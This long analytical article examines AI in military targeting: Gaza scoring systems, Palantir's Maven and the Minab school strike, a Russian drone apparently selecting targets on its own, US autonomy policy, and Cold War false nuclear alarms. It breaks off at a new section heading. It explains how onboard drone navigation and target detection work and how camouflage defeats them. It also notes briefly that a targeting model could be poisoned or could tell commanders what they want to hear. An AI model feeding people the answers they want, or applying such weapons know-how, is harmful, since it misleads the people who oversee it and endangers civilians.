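In most experiments on automation bias, people judge a few dozen suggestions, but armed forces now have software that proposes hundreds or thousands of targets. These are decision-support systems, because a person still formally decides on each strike. But the software affects how many decisions that person has to make and how long they can spend on each. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name one system proposed. Before the American attack on Iran in February 2026, staff condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and one of the targets was a primary school.

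### Scores and cut-offs in Gaza

The Israeli military used two such systems in the war that began in October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike, while Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Much of what the public knows about them comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in a day.

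According to Abraham's sources, engineers trained Lavender on data about known militants, such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. To turn scores into a list, somebody has to choose a cut-off. Suppose software scores 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are militants. A high cut-off might list 15,000 militants and 500 civilians, making about 3 per cent of the names wrong. A lower one might list 24,000 militants and 4,000 civilians, making about 14 per cent wrong. Of the 12,500 names the lower cut-off adds, 28 per cent are civilians, twice the share in the whole list.

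No calculation can show which of these lists is right, because the choice depends on how many civilians a commander is willing to endanger to reach one more militant. That is a policy decision, and so is the definition of a militant. Abraham's sources said that when the military defined Hamas members more broadly, the software began to propose police officers and civil defence workers.

The sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a check of several hundred names found about 10 per cent of them to be wrong. If that sample was representative,

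0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700

people were on the list by mistake. Officers reportedly took about 20 seconds over each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A check of a person's sex would catch very few of the 3,700 errors, since most of the men in Gaza were not militants either.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants and applies a threshold.

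Later reporting gives some support to the second part. In 2025 an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about several people whose files contained a single piece of incriminating evidence, a spreadsheet titled "finals". The officer realised that it was a list of at least 1,000 school students taking exams. That officer evidently did more checking than Abraham's sources described. Standards may have differed between units, and the military has not said how many of the software's proposals officers rejected.

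### What the Maven Smart System does

The American armed forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017 to train software on drone footage. Google worked on the project first but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which monitors civilian harm.

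Maven has two main parts. One is a set of computer vision algorithms that search images and video for objects such as vehicles. The other is a shared screen that combines more than 150 sources of data, including satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Staff can use the screen to plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Maven can also suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, taking account of fuel and munitions, according to Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). In the four-stage model of automation, Maven gathers and analyses information and proposes a choice, and people approve the choice and launch the weapon.

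Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti writes that Claude quickly scans and summarises relevant documents, and that language models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Claude is a general-purpose model, but here it does one bounded task. The familiar risk is that a fact missing from the documents will also be missing from the summary, and a fluent summary gives the reader no hint of the gap. Albergotti does not say whether Claude handled any documents about the school.

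The public accuracy figures are old and cover only the computer vision. Maven's first models found less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited via The Intercept in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Today's models are probably much better, but a single percentage would still not show how often they mark something harmless.

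Software can also detect a vehicle correctly without identifying the people inside, which can lead to an attack on the wrong people. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi identifies the occupants as three farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

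For years the military did not say which strikes had involved Maven. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped identify targets in a particular set of strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

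None of this measures Maven's performance on a target like the one at Minab. The building there had been on a list for years, so the software had nothing to detect, and someone needed to check whether the list was still correct.

### A school on an old list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, fifteen of whom were six years old. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*), while independent investigators counted 157 (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

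The fullest account of how the Minab school strike happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation and said they could share only some of what they knew. They described a series of small failures rather than one disastrous decision.

The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had walls and entrances that separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school operated openly, and Albergotti reports that a search of Iranian business listings was enough to find it.

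At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, unlike the staff at Buncefield, wrote them down in 2019. But the system that held the analyst's remarks had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Seven years later, that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In early 2026 the Pentagon was looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. The Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site, still under its old classification, into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven included it in the recommended targets for the first day.

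A target then passes through several reviews, which traditionally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said that reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would have asked for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did. This arrangement is weak because the software best able to detect the new walls would run only after a person became suspicious, and a reviewer who looked at one picture of a walled building beside a naval base had little reason to suspect anything.

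### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The officials said the order for such a large attack left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which includes working out how each would serve the aims of the operation. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

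Saving that time is useful if people spend it on the targets that need more thought, but dangerous if commanders use it only to add targets. If 0.5 per cent of the entries in a database are out of date in a way that would make a strike unlawful, a list of 100 targets has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a list of 1,000 will include five on average. The error rate is the same, but more civilians die unless the checking grows with the list. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

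Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon units that worked on reducing civilian harm, cutting several teams by about 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people in total. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. These teams map the civilians around a target, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Their review was not compulsory, but it had become routine.

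Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. A review might not have caught the error, since it might have used the same database. One person could hardly have reviewed the whole list. At half an hour per target, 1,000 targets would take one person about three months of 40-hour weeks, or ten people just over a week.

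The need for speed was also much weaker here than in the air defence cases. A building does not move, and analysts had years to check this one. Even in the last days, Centcom could have postponed a doubtful site and struck the rest. In the terms of the earlier model, delay would have done almost no harm, while acting on the false alarm killed more than 150 people. Commanders had a reason to attack many sites at once, because they would lose surprise after the first wave. That justifies a deadline for the whole attack, but not the inclusion of sites that nobody had recently verified.

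### People, databases or software?

Soon after the strike, critics of military AI suspected that Claude or another model had chosen the school. Albergotti's sources said in March that human analysts were to blame because they had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to add public information about the school to the database. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than people can.

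Blaming people and old data has a good precedent. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a military supply agency, but CIA maps and databases did not show the embassy's move to a new building three years earlier. No AI was involved, and the strike went ahead despite an intelligence officer's doubts about the target. A slower process without Maven might therefore have led to the same result at Minab.

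Albergotti's argument that AI would have caught the mistake is weaker, because Maven was in use and did not catch it. Software that could compare images or search business listings helps only if somebody sets it up to check every target. Palantir evidently thought this was possible, since it added such a function after the strike. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies.

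The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation agreed that old data was a problem, but they also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI. For reasons that are unclear, these staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about a target. When no warning appeared, they could take that to mean the file was sound. This is automation bias of omission, as with the Gettysburg's crew, and experiments suggest that it is the kind that is harder to reduce through training.

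Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Even if Palantir is right about the contract, it may still be partly responsible for the problem. Several former senior officers work for the company. Some have high-level clearances and work at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so they were well placed to learn what its users believed about it.

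David Petraeus, a retired general and former director of the CIA, said in NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. That is probably true, but it leaves open what a reviewer could have corrected in the time available. The person who approved the strike relied on a wrong classification, a recommendation based on it, and the absence of any warning. Of these, the classification seems to be the one a reviewer could have corrected, if anyone had been given the job of checking it.

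On the evidence so far, the error came from the outdated database entry, not from Maven. The software probably made matters worse by helping a small staff handle a very long list and by appearing to provide a check that it did not perform. It is impossible to tell from anonymous accounts how much it contributed, especially since the officials also blamed the compressed schedule and the staff cuts.

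### The UN finding and the unreleased report

In September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel set up by the UN Human Rights Council, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

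The mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack but did not conclude that the US knew it was aiming at a school. It based its finding on recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the failure to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective went beyond negligence. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that civil society groups considered verification failures, "including reliance on outdated intelligence", the most likely explanation.

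Ynet also reports that, according to the mission, the US was relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the officials' account of an old entry on a list, although both may have contributed to the strike. The commander's supposed presence would have made the target more urgent and given the US reason to check the building again.

The mission's standard, that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, is useful for thinking about decision-support systems even if one rejects the mission's verdict. Staff who trust a target because the system raises no warning may not feel that they are taking a risk, but they could have opened a recent satellite image. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission's report is not legally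 binding.

The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Officials said in September that the investigation had been all but complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

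Both houses of Congress have included provisions to obtain the report in their draft defence bills. The House version would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, and this deadline would not require it to finish. In *Questions for Congress* (2026), Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn suggest what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

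### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether such software makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Shabibi tried to find out by looking at an earlier war, in Somalia. According to Manson's book, Maven's algorithms arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase there used by US special forces. Airwars compiles a database of American strikes in the country since 2007 from military statements, news reports, social media and other open sources (The Intercept, 2020). Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

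| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

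The higher toll per strike is the better test of whether targeting became less accurate, but the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk to civilians had stayed the same, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The average number of deaths is even less reliable, because one very deadly strike can raise it considerably.

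Other changes could also explain the larger number of strikes. Earlier in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one, even without Maven.

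The Intercept titled the investigation *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The title is correct about the timing, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more cautiously that other factors contributed, and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish in enough cases to draw firm conclusions because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi found no evidence for the claim by Maven's supporters that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge to those supporters, though the looser rules would have hidden a modest improvement in the same data.

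Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Pentagon could test this by recording, for each strike, whether Maven proposed the target, how long people spent reviewing it and whom the strike killed. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country under the same rules, and check whether strikes did less harm when reviewers had more time.

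## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

A person approved the strike at Minab, though on poor information. But on 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and apparently nobody had approved its final target (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times). The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane. Operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. When it got close, onboard software, reportedly trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, selected the exact point to hit.

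Before reaching that point, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

### A human choice, a software choice and a crash

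Ukrainian air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, but they did not know why. A petrol station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but the officials described these stations as civilian objects. People chose the petrol station as a target, so better software would not have corrected that choice.

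The software chose the object and, on the available evidence, worked as its makers intended. It did not mistake a student for a soldier. If the rest of the flight had gone to plan, the drone would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station and might have killed more people.

The flight then failed, and the investigators have not said publicly why. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the building or turned away on seeing people below, although piloted drones crash too. The operators were not controlling this drone, so they could do neither. The people who died were not near the object the software had apparently selected, so the attack is poor evidence of how often such software misidentifies targets.

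### How investigators inferred autonomy

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer for robots and cameras that costs a few hundred dollars.

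The radio silence and missing antennas make it very unlikely that a pilot controlled the drone by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need a pilot either. The minicomputer shows that the drone could process images on board, and the terrain pictures stored on it suggest that the drone navigated by sight. The only direct evidence that the drone could select a target is code listing the types of object it had learned to attack. Ukrainian officials say they could read this code because the Russians had not encrypted it.

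Some of this account depends on officials' claims. Nvidia confirmed the module from photographs of two other drones that had not exploded, and Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Officials say they examined the module from the attack itself, but the public has not seen the code. Even if the drone was able to choose a target, it could have hit the wall while still following its programmed route, before the software had selected anything. Kramer writes only that the target was "most likely" propane tanks.

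Russia was probably testing drones that select their own targets, and this was probably one of them. It is less certain what its software was doing in the last few seconds. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has said that Ukrainian quadcopters had already killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode in 2024.

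### Autonomy or a lost drone

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers using video sent over radio. A jammer blocks that signal with noise, and the pilot loses both the video and control of the drone. Other jammers disrupt GPS, which affects drones that fly to fixed coordinates. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, but the cable limits their range. Each side also hunts the other's pilots.

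Both armies first automated the end of the attack. The pilot picks a target, and software follows it even if the link breaks. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) describes both sides fielding drones that can complete the final seconds alone. A person still chooses the target, so the link has to last until then. If jamming breaks it earlier, the drone is wasted unless it can find a target by itself.

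A simple comparison shows how strong this pressure is. Let h be a pilot's hit rate when the link holds, j the share of flights on which jamming breaks it, and a the hit rate of an autonomous drone. Autonomy produces more hits when

a > (1−j)·h.

Suppose that a pilot with a good link hits the target 60 per cent of the time, but jamming breaks the link on three flights in four. Only 15 per cent of the drones will then hit their targets. An autonomous drone that hits 30 per cent of the time, half the rate of a pilot with a good link, would double the number of hits. An army can therefore gain from autonomy well before the software is as good as a person. This calculation counts only hits on the intended target, so an army that relied on it would ignore the harm to anyone else.

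Public hit rates are rough. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their piloted drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. The software multiplies the hit rate by 1.4 to 8, depending on which baseline is right. Neither source published a controlled trial. The higher figures mainly concern drones that finish an attack on a target a person has chosen, so they don't measure how well software chooses targets.

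Some Ukrainian developers doubted that full autonomy was close. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving without making a product people could be sure of. Both sides have since tested drones that select their own targets, but the drones' reliability is still in doubt. An army may accept a higher failure rate in a cheap, expendable drone than a carmaker could accept in a car.

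### From a camera picture to a target

The Molniya's route-finding probably resembles that of the V2U, an earlier Russian drone. Ukrainian intelligence thinks that, because Ukraine jams GPS so effectively, the V2U navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. In a typical system like this, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route, each with its position. In flight, software looks for distinctive patterns in the camera image, such as a road junction or a bend in a river, and searches the stored pictures for the same arrangement. A match gives the drone's position, which the autopilot uses to correct the course.

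Between matches, the drone estimates its position from its speed and heading. If the heading is wrong by 2 degrees, the drone drifts about 35 metres sideways per kilometre, enough in a city to put an apartment block in its path. Snow, smoke or bomb damage can make the ground look different from the stored pictures, so matches become rarer. A photograph taken from above may also show where a building stands but not how tall it is.

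Recognising a target is a separate task, done by a neural network that engineers train beforehand, on larger computers, with thousands of images of each type of object. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had learned to track objects in virtual reality, presumably meaning computer-generated scenes. In flight, a network of this type usually draws boxes around possible objects in each camera frame and gives each box a label and a score. The software discards boxes that score below a cut-off and picks one of the rest by a fixed rule, such as the highest score. It then steers the drone to keep that box in the middle of the picture until the drone hits the target.

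A small computer can manage this because the hard part, training the network, is already done. One Jetson Orin module from a Russian drone can perform 67 trillion operations a second. A network that needs 20 billion operations per frame would use about 1 per cent of that capacity at 30 frames a second.

Netting or paint that breaks up an object's outline can lower its score below the cut-off, and so can a scene unlike anything in the training images. A harmless object can also resemble a target closely enough to score above the cut-off. People in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software, and have put up nearly 400 kilometres of netting against drones.

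Nobody has published results on whether the sheeting works. If it does, a drone that can't find the tank it was sent to hit will still be flying over a city with explosives on board. It might attack the next most similar object, continue to a fixed point or come down in an empty field, depending on what its programmers chose. For people nearby, that choice may matter more than how often the drone recognizes its target.

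### Is the software more precise than a pilot?

Kramer reports that some experts argue armies should be required to put AI in their weapons, because a weapon that can detect its target before it strikes is safer than a shell that falls wherever it was aimed. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government similarly argued that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Software also doesn't tire, and it keeps tracking the target when jamming cuts off the pilot's view.

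This is a good argument against unguided shells, but a weaker one against piloted drones, because accuracy can mean either hitting the chosen object or choosing the right one. Software may well be better than a frightened pilot at hitting the object and worse at choosing it. In an invented example, a drone attacks whatever it labels a military truck. It recognises 90 per cent of army trucks and wrongly labels 5 per cent of civilian ones as military. In a district with 2 army trucks and 100 civilian ones, it will label on average 1.8 army trucks and 5 civilian ones as military, so almost three-quarters of its possible targets are civilian, even if it always hits the truck it chooses.

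A pilot who made the same errors would do no better, but a pilot can sometimes circle, ask someone else or decide not to attack. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on experience to make a similar reply. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions, but opposes letting it make the decision. He argues that pattern matching cannot judge intent, which is necessary to tell whether a child by a roadside is playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

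The Afghan incident counts against this argument, because human judgement failed there despite plenty of information. Ramos's distinction between environments is more persuasive. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. If a drone with the same error rates as before encountered two warships and one fishing boat at sea, only about 3 per cent of the objects it identified as targets would be civilian. But the sky is not always as orderly as Ramos suggests, as the Patriot and Vincennes incidents showed. The risk depends more on how many harmless objects are nearby, and how closely they resemble targets, than on whether the fighting is in the air or on the ground.

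### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In 2012, the US published the first detailed national policy on such weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive, last revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban the weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains that such judgment means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends a drone to a chosen area to look for a chosen type of vehicle could meet that requirement without approving the vehicle it hits.

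Its testing rules are stricter. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, whose methods would include camouflage and plastic sheeting. It must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, break off, or get more input from an operator. A drone with no link can't get that input, so it would have to be able to break off reliably.

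The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also requires fresh approval if a change in algorithms, targets or surroundings takes a weapon substantially outside what those officials reviewed. Getting fresh approval could be slow in a war like Ukraine's, where new camouflage may force developers to retrain their software. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to such waivers and to the directive's unclear terms. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

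On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but also for much faster adoption, and does not define how much human judgement is appropriate. A Senate bill would put parts of the directive into law and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not spell out what human judgement would look like either.

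The Pentagon's written policies also don't reliably show what it does in practice. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, some were at an early stage, and the principles are separate from the directive.

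### Software the directive leaves out

The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to programs that recommend targets. It may require senior approval twice for a drone that picks out a single fuel tank, but it requires none for Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that leaving out such programs is a serious omission, because they shape a decision before the person who formally makes it has seen anything.

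They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. The extended directive would name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack that involves AI targeting, require a careful human review of every proposed target at each stage, keep records that investigators can audit, and put the software through the same legal reviews as weapons. Accountability and records would help investigators after a bad strike. The review requirement is harder to make effective, because a person with 20 seconds per target can formally comply without reviewing the target carefully. It would need a limit on how many targets each reviewer handles, or a minimum time for each.

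Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that enemies could corrupt a model's training data, or that a model could give commanders the answers they want to hear. Their evidence for these technical failures comes from experiments, not known military accidents. Their case for covering the software doesn't depend on such failures, since old data and too little checking were enough at Minab.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but it could also cover mapping and logistics programs that have little effect on who dies. A narrower rule could cover any software that recommends a person or place to attack.

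### Two more years of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026, about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because Russia objected over procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

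The talks ended after four in the morning with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" that leaves a treaty possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, since a month earlier 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had supported negotiating an instrument. Both are right, but a drafting mandate is a modest result after 12 years, and any member can still block a treaty in 2028. Some observers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, which could produce a treaty faster, though probably without the countries that make many of these weapons.

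Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). It has also tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The two are compatible if the rules separate weapons that target people from those that target equipment, as the Red Cross proposes. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed directly at people, and restrict the rest.

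A ban on targeting people might not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose software was apparently looking for propane tanks. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilian objects, with or without AI. New restrictions could also keep such drones out of cities or require a way to call them off. These restrictions would be hard to enforce, because a drone that picks its own target can carry the same camera and minicomputer as one that follows a pilot's choice. Only the software differs, and investigators could read the Molniya's only because its makers had left it unencrypted.

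## False nuclear alarms, 1979 to 1983

Some states that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons have still promised that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. People also made that decision during the Cold War, but they relied on satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack. Several times between 1979 and 1983, these systems showed attacks that were not happening.

The American system centred on NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Satellites detected the heat of rocket motors, and radars tracked objects in flight. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, to a backup command post in Maryland, and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

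When a sensor picked up something unusual, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, almost seven a day. Another 147 dealt with possible threats to North America. Four alarms in this period reached the next level, a threat assessment conference with senior officers, but none reached the last level, which brings in the president.

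### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four posts showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified records, calls that account a distortion. Software for testing NORAD's computers with a simulated attack had somehow sent its data to the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

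*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) includes a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter describing the response. SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there saw that this data did not match NORAD's display. For example, the display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but working radars detected none.

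Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to formally rule out an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so by either account there was time to spare. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could have landed much sooner.

At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown wrote in his memo that nobody had ordered this. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which is compatible with Brown's account. But Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews were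 on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown's memo is the better evidence because he wrote it within days, although he was also giving the president reassuring points for Congress and the press.

Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated any chance of a recurrence. Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, a computer treated a simulated target as real, and on the second, somebody set a switch at an Australian ground station to the wrong position. No forces reacted, because NORAD was supervising both tests and staff quickly recognised the errors. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a firmer remedy, a separate test centre built at a cost of $16 million.

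### Random twos in June 1980

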